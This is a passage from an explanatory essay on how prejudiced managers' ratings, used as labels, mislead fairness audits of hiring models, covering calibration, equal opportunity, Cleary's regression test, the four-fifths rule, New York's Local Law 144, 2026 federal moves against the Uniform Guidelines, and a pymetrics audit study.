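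Most real prejudice presumably falls between a lottery and a perfect copy. Suppose half the strong women and half the middling women have a career break on their form. The managers mark down 60% of the good women with a break and none of the other women. This is again 210 women, or 30% of the good ones. Only 32% of the strong women with a break and 24% of the middling ones now have good ratings, so the model rejects all 500 women who took a break and selects the other 500.

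The true positive rate for women is 71% (350 of 490) when measured on the ratings, but 50% (350 of 700) when measured on actual performance. The audit still finds a gap between women and men, but a much smaller one than really exists. Predictive value is 70% for both sexes on either measure, because the model selects none of the marked-down women. An auditor who checked only predictive parity would therefore pass a model that rejects half of the good women and none of the good men, even after correcting the labels.

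Whether marking down is related to the model's prediction depends on what is on the form. If managers mark down women who took a career break, the model can detect the break. If they instead mark down women who speak bluntly in meetings, and nothing on the form correlates with bluntness, the errors will be almost unrelated to the model's predictions and equal opportunity will be nearly right. Fogliato and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model would identify hidden offenders more easily than known ones. If this holds for marked-down workers too, the true positive rate computed on the ratings will more often be too high than too low.

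### Managers who overrate men

Equal opportunity also relies on managers never giving a poor worker a good rating. Suppose they rate all the women correctly but give good ratings to 150 of the 500 men who do the job badly. The accurate model still selects 500 men and 500 women. But 650 men now have good ratings, so its true positive rate on the ratings is 77% for men and 100% for women, and an auditor would conclude that it discriminates against men. Its false positive rate on the ratings is zero for both groups, which is correct.

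Liao and Naghizadeh prove two results about models trained to satisfy a fairness metric on biased labels. If raters randomly mark down members of the disadvantaged group, models with equal selection rates or equal true positive rates on the biased labels also have them on the true labels, but models with equal false positive rates do not. If raters randomly overrate members of the favoured group, equal selection rates and equal false positive rates still hold on the true labels, but equal true positive rates generally do not.

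An auditor who relies on equal opportunity therefore assumes that managers underrate women but do not overrate men. Either error widens the gap in average ratings in the same way, and managers can easily make both, like those who rated men 0.25 points too high and women 0.25 points too low.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong, with errors in both directions, and the other group's labels are all correct. A model selects half of the people labeled good in each group, but it selects 67% of the people who are actually good in the group with label errors and only 50% in the other. They call this a "false impression of fairness".

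They also offer a formula for its size. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the ratings, they calculate the gap between the groups' true positive rates in truth as

(TPR − FPR, on the ratings) × (difference between the groups' rates of marking down)

For the copying model this is (1 − 0) × 0.3, or 30 percentage points, which is correct. But the proof assumes that, among people with the same rating, the model's decisions are unrelated to true performance. A copying model meets this assumption by definition. The model that sorted strong from middling candidates violates it, because among women rated not good, it selects 57% of those who do the job well and 33% of those who do not. The same reasoning would give that model a true positive rate of 53% for women, but the correct figure is 57%. The formula is therefore safest for a model that follows individual ratings very closely, and an auditor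 shouldn't apply it to every model that passes.

### Why the scores come out calibrated to the ratings

The model is calibrated by group to the ratings. Strong women score 0.56, and 56% of them have good ratings. The other three scores match the ratings too. But 80% of strong women do the job well. Because 30% of the women who do the job well are marked down at random, a woman's real chance of being good is her score divided by 0.7. A man who scored 0.56 would have a 56% chance of being good, while a woman with the same score would have an 80% chance.

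Ordinary training produces this result because it rewards scores that match the labels. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between a person's score and label. If everyone in a category receives the score s, and a share q of them have good labels, their average squared error is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the score, and it is smallest when s = q. Scoring strong women at their true chance of 0.80 would produce an average error of 0.304. A score of 0.56 reduces the error to 0.246, so training lowers the score.

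A model that could not detect gender would have to give all strong candidates 0.68, the share of good ratings among strong men and women together, and all middling ones 0.51. It would select everyone. It would also fail the calibration test, because 80% of men who scored 0.68 would have good ratings, compared with 56% of women, and an auditor would conclude that the women's scores were too high. But 80% of strong candidates of either gender actually do the job well. The model would therefore fail even though it treats equally good men and women alike, while the model that learned the managers' bias passes.

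Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a model with close to the minimum possible error is also close to calibrated for each group. The minimum is the lowest average error possible for someone who knew each person's features and group. With squared error, the average gap between scores and the rate of good labels in each group is at most four times the square root of the model's excess error over that minimum, so an excess of 0.0001 allows a gap of at most 0.04. The excess can stay large if the features carry little information about a relevant group or if the type of model is too simple. In their experiments on census and criminal-justice data, ordinary models came close to calibration even when group membership was not an input. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the argument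 to large neural networks and many overlapping groups.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a model approaching the lowest possible error must violate equalized odds and selection rate parity if the share of good labels differs between groups. Marking down can create such a difference by itself. In the example, it lowers the share of good labels among women from 70% to 49%, and the two groups' selection rates diverge as the model fits these labels.

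Passing a calibration test is thus weak evidence that a hiring model is fair. An auditor should expect roughly that result from any well-trained model that can detect group membership, however biased the managers' ratings were. Even a useless model that scored every man 0.70 and every woman 0.49 would pass. Liu and colleagues concluded that calibration should satisfy people only if they are already comfortable with using ordinary machine learning in that setting.

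### Why reported accuracy favours the biased model

Measured against the ratings, the copying model in the first example is 100% accurate and the accurate model is only 92.5% accurate, because its predictions differ from the ratings for the 150 marked-down women. Measured against actual performance, the accurate model scores 100% and the copying model 92.5%.

The example with strong and middling candidates has the same problem without a perfect copy. The trained model selects all men and only the strong women, and a rival might select everybody:

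| Share of correct decisions | On the ratings | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 63.5% | 65% |
| Select everybody | 59.5% | 70% |

The developer would keep the trained model. More ratings from the same managers would only confirm that choice, because the model's 4-point advantage comes from predicting whom those managers mark down.

A fairness requirement can sometimes reverse this. Suppose the developer considers only models that satisfy equal opportunity on the ratings, and chooses the one with the fewest errors on those ratings. Among the 2,000 people, selecting only the strong candidates of both sexes gives 830 errors and selecting everybody gives 810, so the developer now selects everybody, which is in fact the better choice. Blum and Stangl prove a general result of this kind, assuming that marking down is random, that both groups have the same share of good people, and that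 the best model is equally accurate for both. Under these assumptions, if the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a third of the data and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, training with equal opportunity finds that model at any rate of marking down below 100%.

The result depends on the errors running in one direction. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in census records, some from good to bad and others from bad to good, and left the men's labels unchanged. When they then required equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%. Some women were now wrongly labeled good, so a model that correctly rejected them would have had a lower true positive rate for women when measured against the labels. Their model came closer to equal true positive rates by accepting far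 more people of both sexes who should have been rejected.

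## The view that ratings are sound enough to judge a model by

These errors are only as serious as the bias in the ratings. Many personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose and assess workers, think supervisors' ratings are imperfect but good enough to check a selection tool against. They checked written tests this way decades before anyone trained a hiring model. They call the measure of performance the "criterion" and target variable bias "criterion bias".

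### The case for ratings

At the call centre, a worker who calms a furious customer or shows a new colleague how to use the software will take fewer calls that day. This looks like poor work in a count of calls, but a manager can give credit for it. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, calls such an omission criterion deficiency. The opposite fault, criterion contamination, is including something unrelated to the job, such as a manager's dislike of an accent. Counts are prone to deficiency and ratings to contamination, so replacing ratings with counts may only exchange one fault for the other. The view is compatible with ratings being biased, and the same text accepts that criterion bias affects them.

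Employers already use ratings to decide on raises, promotions and dismissals. A company that fires people over their ratings can't easily claim that those ratings are worthless for judging a hiring test. But this argument shows only that using ratings for both purposes is consistent, and both uses could be unfair.

A stronger argument is that a selection tool has to be checked against some record of work. If a vendor offers the call centre a game that involves clicking on red dots, the company needs such a record to find out whether the game picks better workers than a lottery would. In many jobs the only record is a rating. An employer who refuses to use ratings will still hire people somehow, perhaps through unstructured interviews that nobody has checked.

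Defenders can also point out that much of the error in ratings is random. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce took 0.52 as the reliability of a supervisor rating in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), on a scale where 1 means no random error. Random error makes a useful test look less useful than it is. A correlation of 0.15 between test scores and ratings would be about 0.21 (0.15 divided by the square root of 0.52) if the ratings had no such error. But this correction doesn't account for prejudice, and the correlation also rises if the test predicts which workers the managers dislike.

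### Cleary's regression test

A test can predict ratings well overall and still be unfair to one group. The standard check comes from the psychologist Anne Cleary's *Test Bias* (1968), which calls a test biased against a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently gives that group predictions that are too low, and biased in its favour if they are too high. Cleary compared the grades of Black and white students at three colleges with the grades predicted from their admissions test scores. At two of the colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups. At the third, the line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

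Personnel psychologists apply the same method to jobs, with ratings usually taking the place of grades. They fit the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

where Y is the rating, X is the test score, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the two groups share one line and the test passes. If b₂ is not zero, one group's line starts higher than the other's. If b₃ is not zero, the lines have different slopes, so an extra point on the test goes with a bigger rise in ratings for one group. As Aguinis and colleagues describe the procedure, the researcher first checks whether adding the two group terms improves the fit by more than chance would explain, then tests slopes and starting points separately.

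The Cleary test is closely related to calibration by group, but it compares average ratings at each score rather than the share of good labels.

Forty years of these studies agreed to an unusual degree. Researchers rarely found different slopes. When the starting points differed, the common line usually predicted higher ratings for minority workers than they received, which by Cleary's definition means the tests favoured them. Aguinis and colleagues cite similar findings from the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. They also cite a review of 85 years of selection research, which found that tests were usually free of predictive bias against minorities and women.

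### How a biased rating moves the line

Suppose the call centre gives its workers a test scored from 0 to 10. Men who score X get an average rating of 2.0 + 0.2X, so those who score 5 are rated 3 on average. The test is equally accurate for women, and they do as well as men on it and at work, so with fair ratings their line would be the same. But the managers rate every woman 0.3 points too low, so the women's line is 1.7 + 0.2X.

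With equal numbers of men and women, the common line is 1.85 + 0.2X. It predicts ratings 0.15 points too high for women and 0.15 too low for men. By Cleary's definition the test is biased in favour of women, even though the test is fair and the bias comes entirely from the managers' ratings.

Now suppose the test itself is unfair. It includes questions about a hobby that more men have, and these lower every woman's score by 1.5 points. A woman who scores 5 is then as capable as a man who scores 6.5, so fair ratings would put the women's line at 2.3 + 0.2X. The common line would predict ratings that are too low for women, and the Cleary test would correctly find bias against them. But if the managers also rate women 0.3 points too low, the women's line drops to 2.0 + 0.2X, the same as the men's.

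| | Men's line | Women's line, fair ratings | Women's line, rated 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 2.0 + 0.2X | 2.0 + 0.2X (passes) | 1.7 + 0.2X (seems to favour women) |
| Test that costs women 1.5 points | 2.0 + 0.2X | 2.3 + 0.2X (biased against women) | 2.0 + 0.2X (passes) |

Although the Cleary test detects no problem, if the company hires people who score at least 6, it will take a man whose expected performance is 3.2 and reject a woman who scores 5 and whose expected performance is 3.3.

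In general, if the test costs women k points and the managers take m points off their ratings, the gap between the two lines is

b₂ = b₁k − m

In the last case this is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.3, or zero. The company can estimate b₂ and b₁ from its records, but it has only one equation for two unknowns, k and m. A test with any amount of bias will pass if the managers have enough of the same prejudice.

Prejudice can also change the slope. If managers took 0.05 points off a woman's rating for every point she scored on the fair test, the line for women would rise by only 0.15 per point, and the test would look less useful for women than for men.

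Marking down would therefore also produce the usual finding, that tests predict higher ratings for minority workers than they receive. Another possible explanation is luck in the test scores. Every score includes some luck, and a person with a high score from a lower-scoring group is more likely to have been lucky. If a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is luck, and the groups' averages differ by 1 point, then among people with the same score, those from the lower-scoring group will have true ability 0.2 points lower on average. Their ratings will fall slightly below the common prediction line even if every manager is fair. Aguinis and colleagues simulated nearly 16 billion samples of workers and concluded that statistical artifacts could explain why tests appear to favor minorities.

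They also doubted that finding no slope differences meant much. Validation studies tend to be small. One review of 406 studies found a median sample of 68 people. Even a very large study can have little chance of detecting a difference when the ratings are noisy and one group is much smaller than the other. Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, likewise argued that Cleary's approach had become a central test for bias despite many shortcomings.

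A hiring model makes the problem worse. The colleges Cleary studied used an admissions test written without reference to their students' grades, so the grades could have exposed a fault in it. If a model trained on ratings can infer gender, it will tend to come close to passing Cleary's test for bias, for the same reason that it is calibrated.

### How defenders dealt with criterion bias

Cleary's definition takes the criterion as given. So do the rival definitions that Hunter and Schmidt compared in *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias* (1976), a leading defence of using tests for the accuracy of their predictions. Nancy Cole's rival definition requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, which is now called equal opportunity. All of these definitions compare test scores with measured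 success, so switching between them does not remove bias from the ratings.

Hunter and Schmidt mainly argued that the choice between definitions is ethical, and they described three positions. Under unqualified individualism, an employer should use whatever predicts performance best, including race or sex if that adds accuracy. Qualified individualism also aims for the best prediction but rules out using race or sex, and the third position accepts quotas. Criterion bias matters most under unqualified individualism. In the example with the fair test, an employer who took that position would lower the prediction for every woman by 0.3 points, because this fits the ratings better. A woman would then need to score 1.5 points higher on the test than a man to get the same prediction. Since 1991 US law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, but a model that infers gender from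 hobbies can have much the same effect without an explicit adjustment.

Defenders of this view have mostly treated criterion bias as a fault to deal with before the comparison begins. They advise employers to analyse the job, define good work, and train supervisors to rate it. These steps are sensible, but they don't measure how much bias remains.

Rotundo and Sackett (1999) addressed the question more directly by testing whether the supervisor's race affects whether a test is found to be biased. Using US Employment Service records from 1972 to 1987, they found no evidence that the test was biased against Black workers, whether Black or white supervisors had rated them. If white supervisors' prejudice had been hiding a bias in the test, ratings from Black supervisors should have exposed it. The result supports the defenders' view, although it wouldn't reveal a prejudice that supervisors of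 both races shared.

The sample was large, but Aguinis and colleagues calculated that it gave little chance of detecting a difference in slopes. The chance was about 10% in the analysis with 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, and about 5% in the analysis with 6,296 Black workers, compared with the 80% that researchers usually want. They estimated that the first analysis would have needed 90,000 white workers, 32,000 Black workers and far more reliable ratings to reach 80%. This criticism applies to slopes and largely does not affect the finding about starting points.

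### Ratings as evidence in court

The US Supreme Court considered whether ratings could prove a test's value in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill in North Carolina required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass general ability tests, and Black workers sued. Shortly before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to study the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed the study, which plant officials ran without him. Supervisors compared workers in pairs and chose the one in each pair who did the better job, and the company checked these rankings against test scores.

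The Court rejected the study. It called the supervisors' standard "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations", because nobody could tell what each supervisor meant by a better job, or whether any two meant the same thing. It also objected that the workers in the study were mostly experienced and white, while the applicants who had to take the tests were younger, less experienced and often not white.

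The Court did not reject ratings altogether. It relied on the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, which let employers validate a test against supervisors' ratings if they developed the ratings carefully and examined them for bias. Vagueness is also easier to fix than bias. If the mill had given its supervisors a form with ten well-defined items, a prejudiced supervisor could still have scored Black workers too low on every one.

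In 1978 four federal agencies replaced earlier rules, including the EEOC's, with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, an employer needs evidence that a selection procedure is valid if it has an adverse impact. Agencies generally judge adverse impact by the four-fifths rule, which compares the selection rates of different groups.

Under the Guidelines, employers should develop rating methods and instructions carefully because subjective judgments may be biased. They should examine every measure of performance for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores, and take particular care when groups differ in measured performance. They must keep test scores out of the ratings. At the call centre, a manager who knows that the model gave a recruit a high score may rate her more generously, and the model will then seem more accurate than it is.

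The Guidelines lack a method for deciding whether ratings have passed this examination. Their definition of unfairness also depends on the ratings. A test may be unfair if one group scores lower on it and the difference does not appear in a measure of job performance. If prejudiced managers create a matching difference in the ratings, the test no longer meets this definition of unfairness.

Bryant and Siegel (2010) discuss this weakness in *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*, in connection with *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*. In that case, a federal court ruled that a telephone company's aptitude test was invalid and discriminated against Latino applicants. They accuse the defence of using the Guidelines' wording to support spurious statistical arguments, and warn that such performance data are vulnerable to bias.

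### The Guidelines in late 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told EEOC chair Andrea Lucas in an opinion that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the Guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

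The opinion also covers the rules on validation, according to *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (The Employer Handbook, 2026), a post on an employment-law blog. In their place, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), aptitude tests and other selection procedures would be presumed job related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well. On this reading, an employer would seldom need a validation study, so the question of whether its ratings were biased would seldom come up.

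The opinion does not amend Title VII or end disparate impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It also does not bind the courts, and *Albemarle* remains a Supreme Court precedent. An employer sued by a private plaintiff over its model may still have to defend the ratings behind it.

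The EEOC is also moving to repeal the Guidelines. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed the rescission among ten planned actions, with a final rule projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. By October, the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's version therefore appears to be formally in place in early December, but it will probably be repealed soon.

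For the government's own hiring, OPM, the federal personnel agency, has already issued an interim rule that deletes references to the Guidelines. The rule still requires employment practices to be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The Guidelines required employers to check ratings for bias, but these general requirements include no specific instructions for doing so.

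### Do objective records vouch for the ratings?

Critics of the Cleary test object that it relies on managers' ratings being fair, which is the point in dispute. The test can show whether a hiring tool's scores match those ratings equally well for each group, but an applicant who says the managers are prejudiced doesn't accept their ratings as the standard. The worked example supports this objection, since the unfair hiring test passed only because the managers were unfair too.

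Defenders reply that records that don't depend on a manager's opinion show similar gaps. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found average differences between Black and white workers on objective measures as well as in ratings. They argue that if prejudice caused most of the gap in ratings, the gap should be much smaller when researchers count output or test people on the work itself.

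*Study Explodes Employment Test Myths*, published by ATD, describes an older study that compared test scores with samples of people's actual work and also gathered supervisors' evaluations. Nearly three-quarters of the study's measures proved valid, and the tests sometimes overestimated how well minority workers would perform. These results support the defenders of ratings. But supervisors were most lenient towards members of their own group, and Black supervisors' ratings matched the tests and work samples most closely, especially when they rated Black workers. The researchers cautioned against relying on ratings from untrained supervisors.

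Similar gaps in a count and a rating are weaker evidence that the ratings are fair than they seem, because the two cover different things. Suppose women at the call centre are somewhat behind men on calls per hour and equally far ahead on complaints resolved, and the two matter equally. Fair ratings would show no gap. If the actual ratings put women as far behind as the call count does, the two gaps match even though the ratings are biased. An objective record may also reflect unfair treatment by managers, as with the salesmen who got the best territories.

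The reply works best for jobs where nearly all of the work can be counted and everyone has the same chance to do well. If a typing pool's ratings show the same gap between groups as its speed and error records, managers probably haven't marked either group down much on average. But that employer could train and check its model on the records instead. Employers mostly use ratings for jobs where counts don't capture the work, and for those jobs they have no objective record that could confirm the ratings are fair.

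## The view that audits should compare selection rates and leave the ratings out

If nothing can confirm the ratings, an auditor can ignore them and compare selection rates, which requires no labels. A manager's prejudice then doesn't affect how the auditor counts a decision.

The copying model from the earlier example looked fair on the ratings, but it selected 50% of men and 35% of women. That gap was evidence of a problem only because equal numbers of men and women in the example did the job well. An auditor who treats a gap in selection rates as a fault has to make a similar assumption about real applicants.

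### Two assumptions about true performance

Friedler and colleagues named this assumption and its main rival in 2016. "We're all equal" means that true performance has the same distribution in every group, so Y* is independent of G. "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded data reflect true performance, so Y equals Y*.

If the groups perform equally well, any gap in their ratings is an error, and a perfect model would select the same share of each, so selection rate parity is the natural metric. If the ratings are accurate, a gap in ratings reflects a real gap in performance, and an auditor can safely use a metric that relies on labels, such as equalized odds. These assumptions can both be false, for example if 50% of the men and 45% of the women do the job well, but managers give good ratings to only 35% of the women.

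Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish between groups having the same innate potential and having the same abilities by the time they apply. If girls get worse maths teaching than boys, women may have the same potential as men but be less prepared for an accounting job. Distrust of ratings supports equal selection rates only if the groups have equal abilities when they apply. Someone who wants equal rates because of the bad teaching needs a moral argument about what employers owe the people it affected. Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule that parity is required exactly when differences come from injustice or measurement error, and give two counterexamples.

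The assumption also has to hold for applicants, who may differ from the population. If the call centre finds most male applicants through staff referrals and most female applicants through a general advertisement, the two pools could differ in ability even if men and women as a whole do not.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, prove which metric goes with which assumption. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in their true performance:

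|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)| > |P(Y* = 1 | G = a) − P(Y* = 1 | G = b)|

A metric fits an assumption only if, whenever the assumption is true, a perfect model satisfies the metric and no model that satisfies it amplifies disparity.

A model with equal selection rates can never amplify disparity, because the gap between its selection rates is zero. If the groups truly perform equally well, a perfect model also has equal selection rates, and both conditions hold. If they don't, requiring equal selection rates lowers the best possible accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz show that this maximum, averaged over the two groups, is 1 minus half the gap in true performance. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women do the job well. A model that selects exactly the men who do the job well must also select 60% of the women, so at least 10% of all the women are selected wrongly. At best, it is right about all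 the men and 90% of the women, for an average of 95%.

For equalized odds, the proof uses the formula for selection rates given earlier, TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates is

|TPR − FPR| × (gap in the share of good labels)

The first factor is never more than 1, so the model cannot amplify disparity if the labels are correct. In the call centre's first confusion table, the true and false positive rates were 0.8 and 0.2, and the shares of good labels were 50% and 30%. The difference between the rates, 0.6, times the 20-point gap in good labels gives 12 points, which is the gap between the selection rates of 50% and 38%. But if managers had marked down group b, and half of each group really did the job well, all 12 points would be amplification, even though the model would still satisfy equalized odds on the ratings.

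Some writers had paired accurate data with calibration instead. Yeom and Tschantz argue that calibration gives little protection once an employer applies a threshold. For example, everyone in group a might score 0.51 and everyone in group b 0.49, with both scores exactly right. A threshold of 0.5 would then select all of group a and none of group b, turning a 2-point gap in performance into a 100-point gap in selection.

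Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true in practice. They also define intermediate assumptions that depend on how biased the data are, so an auditor must estimate the bias before using them. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test as a reason to investigate the model and its labels, and do not offer a method for forcing models to pass.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have used a looser version of selection rate parity since the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Investigators also consider whether chance could explain the gap, commonly by checking whether the difference in selection rates is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

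If one group is selected at a rate of 50% and another at 38%, the impact ratio is 0.76. With 100 applicants in each group, a two-proportion z-test gives a z-score of 1.7, so the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the z-score is 5.4, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Because the rule uses a ratio, the same percentage-point gap can pass or fail depending on how selective the employer is. A company that selects 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although it rejects women 2.5 times as often as men. A company that selects 10% of men and 7% of women has a ratio of 0.7 and fails.

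Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can defend itself with a validation study, which may rely on the ratings that the auditor left out. In practice, many vendors of hiring tools try to avoid the need for such a defence. Hertweck and colleagues note that vendors treat the rule as a hard constraint, although regulators meant it as a rule of thumb.

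Federal enforcement is weakening in late 2026. The EEOC has moved to repeal the Guidelines, and in July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio, but investigators can use them to see which workforces look unusual.

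In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact law as one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. In her view, the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Selection rates alone can't show whether it does, though they can give someone a reason to check.

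### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to publish impact ratios. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

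The law requires no record of performance and sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 meets the audit requirement, though it also gives rejected applicants some useful evidence.

Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the resulting "null compliance," in which an outsider often can't tell whether a company that posts no audit broke the law or decided that the law did not apply. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. It is not yet clear how much of that effort will go into hiring audits.

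### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* studied 4 million applications screened by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with computer games. The vendor's records ran from December 2018 to December 2022 and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each application had a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers probably did not consider most of those applicants further.

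Researchers at pymetrics had already compared selection rates across all applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest.

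They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines judge discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they corrected for the number of tests. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883, compared with 6 of 748 for Hispanic applicants and 4 of 877 for white applicants.

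The results for Black applicants varied by occupation:

| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 2 of 8 |
| Legal | 0.82 | 2 of 11 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.81 | 8 of 48 |
| Management | 0.87 | 5 of 34 |
| Business and financial | 0.83 | 16 of 115 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 3 of 41 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 2 of 64 |

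Some of these groups are very small, and more than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code. But averages easily hide the problem, since only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8 in the table. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

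Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide a disparity because one job can offset another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The disparity can be hidden even if the warehouse model favours no one. Suppose that model selects 70% of 800 Black applicants and 70% of 200 white applicants. The finance model selects 30% of 200 Black applicants and 50% of 800 white applicants, a ratio of 0.6. Pooled, the two models select 62% of Black applicants and 54% of white applicants. An auditor would conclude that Black applicants were doing better, but their pooled rate is higher because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

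New York's guidance for Local Law 144 appears to encourage this mistake. It describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its sample calculation seems to merge all the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position.

The true number of affected positions could be higher or lower than the study found. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted. Using the uncorrected tests would raise the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 82 to 136, but more of those results would be due to chance.

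### What the pymetrics models learned to predict

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited pymetrics' software in 2020, with funding from pymetrics and with some of its staff as co-authors. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how pymetrics chose its target. A pymetrics analyst first asked the client how it assessed performance in the role. The client's current employees then played pymetrics' games, and the client supplied its existing performance data on them. The high performers, usually 50 to 100 people, became the "in group", and the model learned to distinguish them from an "out group" drawn from pymetrics' database of players.

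Managers' prejudice can enter this process through the in group. If equal numbers of men and women do a job well but managers mark down 30% of the good women, an in group of everyone with a good rating will be 59% men. The model will then tend to favour whatever style of play is more common among men. The out group consists of other players rather than the client's poor performers, so a habit that good and bad employees at the company share can still raise an applicant's score.

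Bommasani and colleagues can't tell whether any of this caused the disparities they found, because their data contain scores and decisions but no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The client's performance data could have been ratings, sales or something else. Biased ratings could explain a low impact ratio, but so could a workforce shaped by earlier discrimination, games that one group plays differently for reasons unrelated to work, or a real difference between the applicants. The study is good evidence that position-level disparities exist and that pooled audits miss them, but not evidence of how biased the managers were.

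Wilson and colleagues had concluded that pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, as it had promised. The two findings are compatible because the test before release used a sample of players from the database, typically more than 10,000 with equal numbers from each group, whereas the later study used each job's actual applicants. A model that passes on the sample can still fail on the applicants. The 2020 audit also examined only a few models.

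One part of that audit supports using selection rates. Wilson and colleagues fed the software manipulated in-group data to see whether a client could get a biased model released, and they never succeeded. The software either found a model that passed the four-fifths test or failed to produce one it could release. The test therefore limited how far a bad target could lower a group's selection rate, at least in the test sample, without anyone having to know what was wrong with the target. However, the auditors did not examine whether the games had anything to do with job performance.

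### Equal rates and careless selection

An employer can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from another. Suppose the call centre selects 400 of the 500 men who would do the job well, then draws 400 of the 1,000 women by lottery. The impact ratio is 1, but only about 200 of the selected women will do the job well. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can happen without bad intent, when a developer has little training data on one group. The damage may also last, because even fair managers will then give the selected women lower ratings on average, and the next model will learn from those ratings.

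A defender of selection rates can reply that an employer has its own reasons not to hire by lottery. This is less reassuring for a small group, where poor choices do the company little harm. An auditor could also check whether higher-scoring women later get better ratings than lower-scoring women. If managers mark down good women at random, the comparison still works, because every woman's chance of a good rating falls by the same proportion. But the auditor is then using the ratings again, and has to assume that managers do mark women down at random.

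### When one group is better qualified

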